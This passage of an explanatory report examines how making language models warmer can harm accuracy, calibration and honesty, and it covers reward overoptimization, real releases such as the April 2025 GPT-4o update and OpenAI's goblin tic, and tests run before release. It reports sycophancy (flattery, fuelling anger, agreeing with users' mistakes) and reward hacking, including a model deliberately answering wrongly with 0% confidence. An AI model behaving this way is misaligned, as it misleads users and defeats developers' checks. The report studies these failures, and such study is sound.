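In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the scores that the smaller models gave the language model's outputs kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and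 then fell.

One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model selects the highest-scoring one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score follows approximately

d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is at most about log n − (n − 1)/n. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 4,096 would lower it to 0.88, even though the reward model would report an improvement. Gao's team found that larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem. Bharadwaj's team lists later remedies, including combining several reward models and using a different mathematical penalty to limit how far the assistant moves.

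Optimizing for a preference reward does not always increase sycophancy. Sharma's team found that best-of-n sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, giving in to a user's suggested answer and repeating a user's mistakes. But during Claude 2's RL training, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. The model was already sycophantic when RL began, so the reward can't have been the only cause.

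Bhattacharjee's team has since tested rewards closer to those a developer might use for personality tuning. They had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics encouraged it. The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with RL for 1,000 steps on each rubric and on a matching rubric that favoured the opposite value.

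Models trained for the values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposite values and 37.9% with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, training for the value led to more inappropriate agreement than training for its opposite, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The overall gap grew with training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, with no sign of levelling off.

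This is good evidence that a kindly worded rubric can teach a model to agree too much, but the effect was small. The rubrics added only 2 points to the neutral judge's 37.9%. The researchers had also chosen these values because they seemed likely to cause the problem. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. A developer who rewards supportiveness could probably avoid some of the harm with a rubric that also gives credit for correcting the user.

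### Measuring calibration

A wrong answer can do more harm if the model presents it with confidence. Expected calibration error measures how far confidence and accuracy differ. As *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) explains, researchers group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

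ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Six answers fall in the high-confidence bin, with an average confidence of 90%, and four of them are right (67%). The other four fall in the low-confidence bin, with an average confidence of 60%, and two of them are right (50%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 23.3 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 23.3 + 0.4 × 10 = 18 points.

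The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be large. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical exam answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the answers to which it gave a similar probability.

A model's stated confidence can have low calibration error and still not be useful. For example, a model that gets 70% of questions right and always states 70% confidence has no calibration error, but a user can't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing would.

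### What post-training does to calibration

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early measurement of calibration before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074, with confidence measured as the probability GPT-4 gave to each answer letter. Post-training changed far more than GPT-4's tone, so this result can't show what a change of personality alone would do.

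The increase also doesn't mean that GPT-4 had lost information about how likely its answers were to be right. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. Choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time makes the model right in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always choosing A makes it right in 70%. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the model's probability of choosing A towards 100%, and that probability stops reflecting how often A is right. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%.

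Much of this distortion can be corrected by rescaling the model's confidence scores, which still contain useful information. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices* found a value of T = 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on a two-choice geography test. At that value, a 96% probability becomes 72%. The answers keep the same ranking, so accuracy doesn't change. *Rational Tuning* used a different correction and kept GPT-4o's calibration error below 5% on every benchmark it used.

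In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration for written answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, while post-trained assistants were often miscalibrated and typically overconfident.

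The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the one trained with DPO was much worse calibrated than the base model or the one trained only with SFT. They attribute this to the training objectives. SFT, like pretraining, penalises a model for giving too much or too little probability to the next token. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering that confidence would reduce its loss, so training tends to remove the error. DPO and most forms of RL don't penalise miscalibration in this way.

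This suggests that tuning a personality with SFT should damage calibration less than tuning it with DPO or RL. But the argument covers only questions like those in the training data. A model trained on warm replies that contain mistakes would learn probabilities that match those replies, including the mistakes. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, even in base models, so the argument may not apply to current reasoning models.

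### Rewards for sounding sure

People often ask a model to state its confidence in words or as a number, and temperature scaling doesn't directly affect these statements. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models treat them. They took answers from RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version of an answer above the otherwise identical low-confidence version, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected that answer.

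The effect of this bias on trained models is less clear than Leng and colleagues suggest. They write that ordinary RL made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. On GSM8K with step-by-step answers, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

Rising accuracy explains the discrepancy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the error to the accuracy gives the average confidence. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, while average confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%. By the same calculation, confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. RL made the model state higher confidence, as expected from the reward models' bias, but in most cases accuracy rose by more. If a personality update raised confidence without improving accuracy, the same bias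 would increase the calibration error.

Leng's team proposed two remedies. The first trains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence when the answer is good, and the reverse when it is bad. The second removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer, then adjusts the score r by

2(r − r̄)(c − 0.5),

where r̄ is a running average of past rewards and c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points if the model states 90% confidence, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8.

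On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, the second remedy cut Llama3-8B's calibration error from 0.17 with ordinary RL to 0.05 and barely changed accuracy. But AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the model was less confident on average but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The method also relies on the reward model to identify good answers. If that model scores charming wrong answers too highly, the method will reward confidence in them.

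### Rewarding accurate confidence

When the right answers are known, a developer can reward calibration directly. One way is to subtract (c − y)² from the reward, where c is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is smallest when c = p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right.

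A model can avoid any penalty under that incentive by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking, shows experimentally that it can occur with practical datasets, and gives conditions that prevent it.

If the reward for a right answer is too small relative to the confidence penalty, a model can score better by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose a right answer adds λ points, and the model has probability p of being right when it tries. If it tries and reports its confidence honestly, its expected score is λp − p(1 − p), where the second term is the expected penalty. If it deliberately answers wrongly with 0% confidence, it scores 0. Trying therefore scores higher only if λ is greater than 1 − p. With λ = 0.2, the model would do better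 to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 80%. With λ = 1, trying always scores higher unless success is impossible.

A second obstacle is that a model may state 95% confidence almost every time, which leaves RL few examples of lower confidence to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this with a round of SFT before RL, which teaches the model to use a wider range of confidence levels. The targets come from the model's own sampled answers, but the model isn't trained to imitate wrong reasoning. Across 16 benchmarks and several kinds of RL, this improved calibration and how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

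These methods could help a developer who is tuning a personality. The developer could train the model on factual questions with a confidence reward alongside the training for tone. The methods would not directly cover advice on personal matters, where there is often no answer key.

### Calibration and tone alone

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures calibration before and after a change of tone alone. The comparisons for GPT-4, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B all involved much broader post-training. The closest evidence comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that base models were well calibrated whether they answered in a word or phrase or in a full sentence. Those two styles differ in format, and neither was friendly or reassuring.

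In the Oxford experiment, warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by about 7 percentage points. If an overconfident model's stated confidence stayed the same, its calibration error would rise by the same amount. The error would rise more if the training also made the model sound more certain, and less if it made the model more tentative.

The confidence percentages a model reports would miss part of tone's effect on calibration. In the earlier example, the warm reply about colds sounds more certain about recovery than the neutral one, yet a model could write either and report the same confidence when asked. Measuring the effect would therefore also require asking people how certain each reply sounds and comparing their judgements with how often the replies are right.

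## What happened in released products

Complaints that an update has made a chatbot worse are often hard to check. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, VentureBeat reported. The older GPT-3.5 improved over the same months.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability, despite the steep drop in its score. Every number in the test was prime, so a model's score could fall from 100% to 0% if it switched from always answering "prime" to always answering "not prime". GPT-4's behaviour had changed, and users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results. Liu and colleagues later saw something similar in their Thinking and Feeling models, whose accuracy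 changed because their bias toward particular answers had shifted.

Outsiders could only compare the two versions of GPT-4, because they didn't know what OpenAI had changed. Since 2025, developers have explained several releases themselves.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had been trying to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

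By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

According to the fuller account OpenAI published on 2 May, developers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model. This update combined changes in how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

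To see how this could happen, suppose the existing rewards score an honest reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.2 points towards flattery. The honest reply still leads by 0.3 points after any one change and by 0.1 after any two. After all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.1, and RL starts to make flattery more likely. Testing each change separately would miss this. OpenAI has not published the actual weights, and the effects of changes to memory or data may not simply add together.

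OpenAI's checks before release included tests of mathematics, coding, chat and safety, and hands-on use by experienced staff. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The offline tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' unease, and it released the update.

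The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, partly because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added as a reward. A model that learns to earn thumbs-up should get more of them even if its advice hasn't improved. Side-by-side preferences have a similar weakness, since people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies as better.

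The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is fairly weak. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and in its second, several changes acting together. The two explanations are compatible, but neither statement describes an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to find out what it contributes. OpenAI could have retrained the model without the thumbs-up reward, then without the memory change, and compared how sycophantic the resulting models were. OpenAI itself claimed only that each change "may have played a part".

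OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) has since tested several models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. Agreement with the user rose most when the models received a memory profile, a summary of what they had learned about that person, with an increase of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic even with invented material unrelated to the user, so some of the effect may come from having more text in the prompt. These results make it plausible that memory contributed to the GPT-4o problem, but they don't show how much OpenAI's change contributed.

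OpenAI did not report that GPT-4o had become worse at mathematics or coding. The model gave worse replies, but there is no sign that it had lost the ability to give better ones. OpenAI tried a new system prompt first, which also suggests that its staff thought instructions could change much of the behaviour. The update provides little evidence about warmth itself, because OpenAI changed the rewards and the data along with the personality.

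OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. Previously, its tests for hallucination and deception had mostly tracked progress and had not directly blocked releases. It also promised to:

- test for sycophancy before every release
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction
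- let volunteers try some updates early
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations
- offer a choice of several default personalities.

### A warmer GPT-5, August 2025

Users complained that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was too cold, and OpenAI made it less formal within weeks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the model would use phrases like "good question" and "great start" more often. OpenAI said its new internal tests showed no increase in flattery.

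This is the clearest case of a company making a popular model warmer and reporting that the expected harm did not follow. It fits the view that a developer can make a model friendlier without making it much more sycophantic, at least when the change is small. The company added a few stock phrases, a much smaller change than the caring-friend style in the Oxford experiment.

But OpenAI gave only the conclusion. How much it proves depends on the number of prompts, the definition of flattery and the smallest increase the tests could have detected. The definition matters because "good question" is itself a compliment, and saying it about a poor question is mild flattery. Since the tests found no increase, either they didn't count such phrases or the model used them only when users deserved them. The tests also measured only flattery, so they would miss mistakes like those the Oxford models made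 on plain trivia questions.

### The Nerdy personality and the goblins

The choice of personalities that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update caused ChatGPT to overuse the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times in the model's replies asked colleagues to include them in the search. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

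Nobody was very alarmed until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures increased again. This time OpenAI traced them to users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's playful system prompt could explain some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it.

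OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to examine answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. They compared the rewards for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

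OpenAI has not published the size of the advantage, but it could have been small. In RL with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, giving answers that mention a goblin 0.1 points more reward would eventually multiply their odds by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. For a rare word, that means about 170% more answers containing it.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions in both conditions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion, though from a much lower starting point without the prompt.

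Later training could then reinforce the habit. Developers often reuse answers written during RL as examples for SFT, so a model can learn to imitate a tic that was rewarded in an earlier round. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

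OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins to the model's prompt in Codex.

This explanation has much better evidence than the one for GPT-4o. OpenAI identified a specific reward, compared answers to the same tasks, and followed the habit through training. But it did not report training a model without the Nerdy reward. A second reward that favoured playful metaphors everywhere could also have made goblins more common in both conditions at the same pace, although the audit makes this less likely. The drop in goblin mentions after OpenAI retired Nerdy doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because removing the source of two thirds of the mentions would reduce the total even if the reward had no effect.

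OpenAI reported no loss of accuracy or reasoning. It contrasted the goblins with ordinary bugs, which show up as falling test scores. The case shows that a reward for one optional personality can change how a model writes for all users. Mukherjee and colleagues had found that sycophancy taught on one subject spread almost completely to others. The goblin habit spread between prompts in a commercial system.

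The same could happen with a more harmful habit. If a company rewarded a supportive personality and the reward also favoured agreement, the model might also agree more with users who had never chosen that personality. This would be harder to detect, because a program can't count corrections the model failed to make as easily as it can count mentions of goblins.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

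In early March 2026, users began reporting that Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and edits software and calls other programs, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes. Only one, which aimed to make its responses shorter, concerned how the model communicated.

| Change | In effect | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
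| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Lower coding quality |

Anthropic deliberately cut the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, and the company eventually restored the old default.

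The bug came from an attempt to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code cleared old reasoning at every later turn instead of just once, as intended, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Two unrelated experiments hid the problem from Anthropic's staff, who took more than a week to find the cause.

The length limits came with Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write a lot. Anthropic told Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more. It tested the instruction for several weeks and saw no decline. After the release, it took lines out of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits.

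This is the best causal evidence from any of these releases, because the weights stayed the same and removing individual lines shows what each one contributed. A style instruction did interfere with a task here.

The size of the effect is less certain. Anthropic did not name the evaluation, give a margin of error or say whether 3% meant percentage points. It also reported the drop from one evaluation among several. If a company ran twenty evaluations on a harmless change, there would be a 64% chance of at least one crossing the usual 5% significance threshold. Two models dropped on the same evaluation, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though both runs probably used the same tasks. Anthropic also said that the limits caused the drop in combination with other prompt changes, so the same two sentences might be harmless in another product.

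It is unclear why the limits lowered scores. Text between tool calls can serve as working notes, and a model held to 25 words may leave out a plan or an observation that it would need later. Anthropic had noted that Opus 4.7's verbosity made it better at hard problems. But Opus 4.6, which was less verbose, also scored 3% lower under the limits, so the drop wasn't confined to a model that relied on writing at length. Both models could also still reason before answering, since the limits did not mention reasoning. Anthropic could test the working-notes explanation by limiting the text between tool calls and the final response separately.

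The dates show how hard it is to identify a cause from users' complaints. The length limits lasted four days and began after people had been complaining for six weeks, so a terser Claude did not cause the early complaints. Someone using Claude Code in the first week of April might have encountered the lower effort setting, the bug, or both, and would probably have described either as Claude getting worse. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface had none of these problems.

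Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable will go out gradually, after a longer trial period. More of its staff will also use the public version of Claude Code.

### When writing suffered instead

Focusing on a model's other abilities can also make its writing worse. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, someone told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy and hard to read compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth it sometimes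 neglected one thing while focusing on another.

OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 in February 2025 partly for its natural conversation and help with writing. When it introduced GPT-5.2, it emphasised spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects. The two models therefore differed in much more than how much attention OpenAI gave to their writing.

Altman's explanation was about how OpenAI's staff spent their time. He didn't say that training a model to reason had damaged its prose, and he offered no experiment that could distinguish damage from neglect. Neglect would be easier to fix, since a later model could reason and write well if OpenAI spent more time on writing. If the two abilities interfere with each other inside the model, though, improving one will tend to worsen the other. Altman said he expected even coding models to write well.

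Neglect could also reduce accuracy. A team that spends two months making an assistant more charming may spend less time checking its answers, and the assistant could become less accurate than a rival's even if the charm itself did no damage. The laboratory experiments on warmth would not detect this because they change only the training data.

### Comparing one company's model with another's

Developers publish little about individual updates, so one alternative is to compare finished models and see whether the friendlier ones make more mistakes. Several groups now measure how models behave in conversation. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) introduced software tools for measuring personality traits, partly in response to cases such as the wordy, emoji-filled experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena. Such tools can show that a model's manner has changed, but they don't measure how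 the change affects its accuracy.

A much larger comparison, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, looks at effects on users. It scored 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models on 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They were often good at emotional support but often poor at helping users learn for themselves.

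A language model did the scoring, and human experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.667, meaning that agreement was about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. That is good enough for broad comparisons, but scoring errors could hide small differences.

The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. This may mean that a model can be supportive without being safe, but it doesn't show that being supportive makes a model less safe. Models from different companies also differ in size, training data, safety training and how long they reason. If the friendliest model made the most mistakes, any of these could be the reason. With only ten models, a correlation between friendliness and errors would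 have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The rankings also changed with the choice of benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure.

James Zou, who helped measure how GPT-4's answers about prime numbers changed in 2023, later studied how long findings about language models stay true. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims on 20 models, which eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect and estimated how much of it remained on 30 September 2026. They counted a claim as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. For example, a claim that a bias changed 40% of answers would expire once the trend fell to 8%, even if a few models still showed the bias strongly.

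By this measure, 22 of the claims had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. Many expired claims concerned things older models couldn't do, such as counting letters. Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that a tendency to overthink simple arithmetic disappeared within about six weeks of being described, while a stereotype of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

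Six of the eleven claims about sycophancy and deception no longer held. Newer models are much less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But they have a stronger tendency to praise something more when the user has said they like it. Gubailovsky's headline, which translates roughly as models flattering "more and more", applies to this increase in praise, not to sycophancy in general.

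The contrast fits companies' incentives in training. A model that gives up a correct answer scores lower on tests with an answer key, but praise for a poem can't be checked that way. Sharma and colleagues had already found that Claude 2 became more likely during RL to praise work that its users liked. Preference ratings may still encourage such praise in newer models, but Queen and Zou did not test that explanation.

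Results from released products affect how far to trust the older experiments. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from models that developers have since replaced. His example is a study of students and AI, published in April 2026, that tested only GPT-4o. The Oxford warmth experiment was published the same month and used models that were just as old.

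Still, Queen and Zou tested models as companies had released them. The Oxford experiment tested what happens when someone then makes a model warmer. A new model might disagree with mistaken users at release but start agreeing with them after warmth training, and no survey of released models would reveal this.

We also can't tell from the trends why a flaw faded or grew. Newer models are larger, reason for longer and have had more RL, and their developers have usually read the papers that described the flaw. A company might even have trained on the published test questions. Personalities changed at the same time, so a flaw's decline over two years is almost no evidence of whether making those models friendlier helped or hurt.

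## Tests that would catch a regression before release

A developer can learn much more before a release than outsiders can afterwards, because it has the old model, the new one and the training data. Suppose a company has trained its assistant to be warmer and wants to know whether this damaged the assistant's other abilities. Most of the tests it needs already exist, but a change of tone can distort the results of several of them.

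### Three models, identical questions

The company should ask the old model, the warm model and a control the same questions. If the company used SFT, the control is a model trained on the same conversations with neutral replies. If it used RL, the control is a model trained on the same prompts with every reward except the one for warmth. If it only changed the system prompt, the control is a prompt of similar length that doesn't mention style.

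The release decision should depend on how the warm model compares with the old one, because users are affected by the whole loss of ability, whatever caused it. The control shows whether to fix the tone or the training examples and settings.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to run such a comparison. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%, and compared each version with one trained only on correct advice. He also ran a null test, in which each model answers every question twice, so any difference between the runs is noise. On questions about self-interested behaviour, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. A company that skips this test could mistake a difference of that size for an effect of warmth.

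### Crossing the questions with contexts

Under every personality setting it offers, the company should ask each factual question in four versions: plain, with a sentence expressing distress, with a false belief, and with both. The last version is needed because the Oxford models made some of their worst errors when a sad user also stated a false belief. EmoFact adds emotion to factual questions but rarely adds a false belief as well.

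The effect of distress on the damage is then

(warm − old, distressed user) − (warm − old, plain question),

where each term is an accuracy. If warmth training costs 3 points on plain questions and 8 with distressed users, distress accounts for 5 points of the loss.

The wording of these versions can easily spoil the comparison. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited SycEval, a benchmark in which a user objects either before or after the model answers. SycEval had reported that models gave in more often to early objections. But in the two mildest forms of objection, only the early version named the answer the user wanted. Gupta's team wrote late objections that also named an answer, and this change alone made models adopt the user's answer 14.1 to 49.5 points more often. With naming held constant, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

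Even the position of the answer-format instruction can change the results. When Gupta and colleagues moved it from the objection to the original question, one model gave in 19 points more often and another 8 points less often. The company should therefore change only the feature it means to test between versions.

A company should also test its model with reasoning switched on and off. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, Kaplan's Qwen model scored 1 point below the control with reasoning on, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points below the control, and the share of harmful medical answers rose from 2% to 42%. Kaplan trained the model on bad advice, so tuning its tone may have a different effect. But a company that tests its model only with reasoning on and then offers a faster mode without reasoning would be releasing an untested mode.

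### Separate scores and a fixed threshold

Accuracy, instruction following, calibration and sycophancy need separate scores, because a total can hide a loss in one of them. In an early run of Kaplan's experiment, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of the seven had clearly changed. Sycophancy itself may need several scores. *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3 between the parts of Syco-bench, which include taking the user's side and accepting delusions.

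| Score | Questions | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Factual questions answered in free text | Share correct in each version |
| Instruction following | Requests with limits that a program can check | Share that meet every limit |
| Calibration | The same factual questions, with stated confidence | Calibration error, AUROC, and people's ratings of how certain the reply sounds |
| Sycophancy | Factual questions, opinions and users' own work | Rise in agreement when the user states a view |

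The company also has to check that the new model is warmer, since an update that changes nothing will pass every other test. The usual tools for this vary in quality. Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of individual replies from 1 to 5 and used the median ratings to rank pairs of replies to the same question. They then checked how often several automatic measures ranked the pairs the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings matched the human ones 80% of the time and GPT-4o's 78%, but those of SocioT Warmth, the metric in the Oxford experiment, matched only 31% of the time. SocioT Warmth measures warmth, not empathy, which may explain part of the gap. The Oxford team had also used human raters.

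Before anyone sees the results, the company should write down how large a loss in each score would block the release. Otherwise, staff who want to ship the update can find a reason to dismiss a bad score. The company should also name in advance a handful of comparisons that can each block a release on their own, and require stronger evidence from the rest. Four scores, four versions of each question and four personalities make 64 comparisons, and about three of them would look significant at the 5% level even if nothing had changed.

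### Negative flips

A negative flip is a question that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose both models answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The new model might have answered the same 800 correctly, or it might have missed 60 of them and got 60 others right. The average is 80% in both cases, but in the second case users who ask any of the 60 missed questions now get a wrong answer.

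Real updates can make a model miss many questions it used to answer correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.1 scored only 0.6 points below Llama 3. Yet it missed 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. To score that close, it must have correctly answered about 260 questions that Llama 3 had missed.

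Researchers define the negative flip rate in two ways, so published figures are easy to misread. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of flips by the total number of questions, which would give Llama a rate of 9%. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of questions the old model got right, which gives 29%.

*MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates that improved performance less. Personality updates usually aren't meant to improve accuracy, so an unchanged average score is especially weak evidence that they did no harm. Flips matter most when they are concentrated in one subject. A warm model might improve on geography and get worse on questions where the truth is unwelcome, such as whether a symptom is serious. The company should sort the flips by topic and by version of the question, then have someone read them.

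Some flips happen by chance, though. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, running it twice will produce a negative flip 25% of the time. If a fifth of the questions are like this, 5% of all answers will turn wrong between runs and another 5% will turn right. Many of Llama's flips were probably similar, because they were concentrated among questions where the old model had been unsure. Running the old model twice shows how many flips to expect by chance, and only flips beyond that number are evidence of damage from the update.

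*MUSCLE* also describes an adapter trained to keep the new model compatible with the old one. It reduced negative flips while mostly preserving the gains. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, but only one of their three examples had a clear net gain, because the old model also got some of those requests wrong. In a personality update, sending requests back would also give users two personalities.

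### How many questions

Suppose the old model gets 80% of questions right. After the update, 8% of all answers turn from right to wrong and 5% turn from wrong to right, so accuracy falls to 77%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing the two averages. Each question then scores −1 if the answer turned wrong, +1 if it turned right and 0 otherwise. The mean is −0.03, and the variance is

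0.08 + 0.05 − 0.03² = 0.129.

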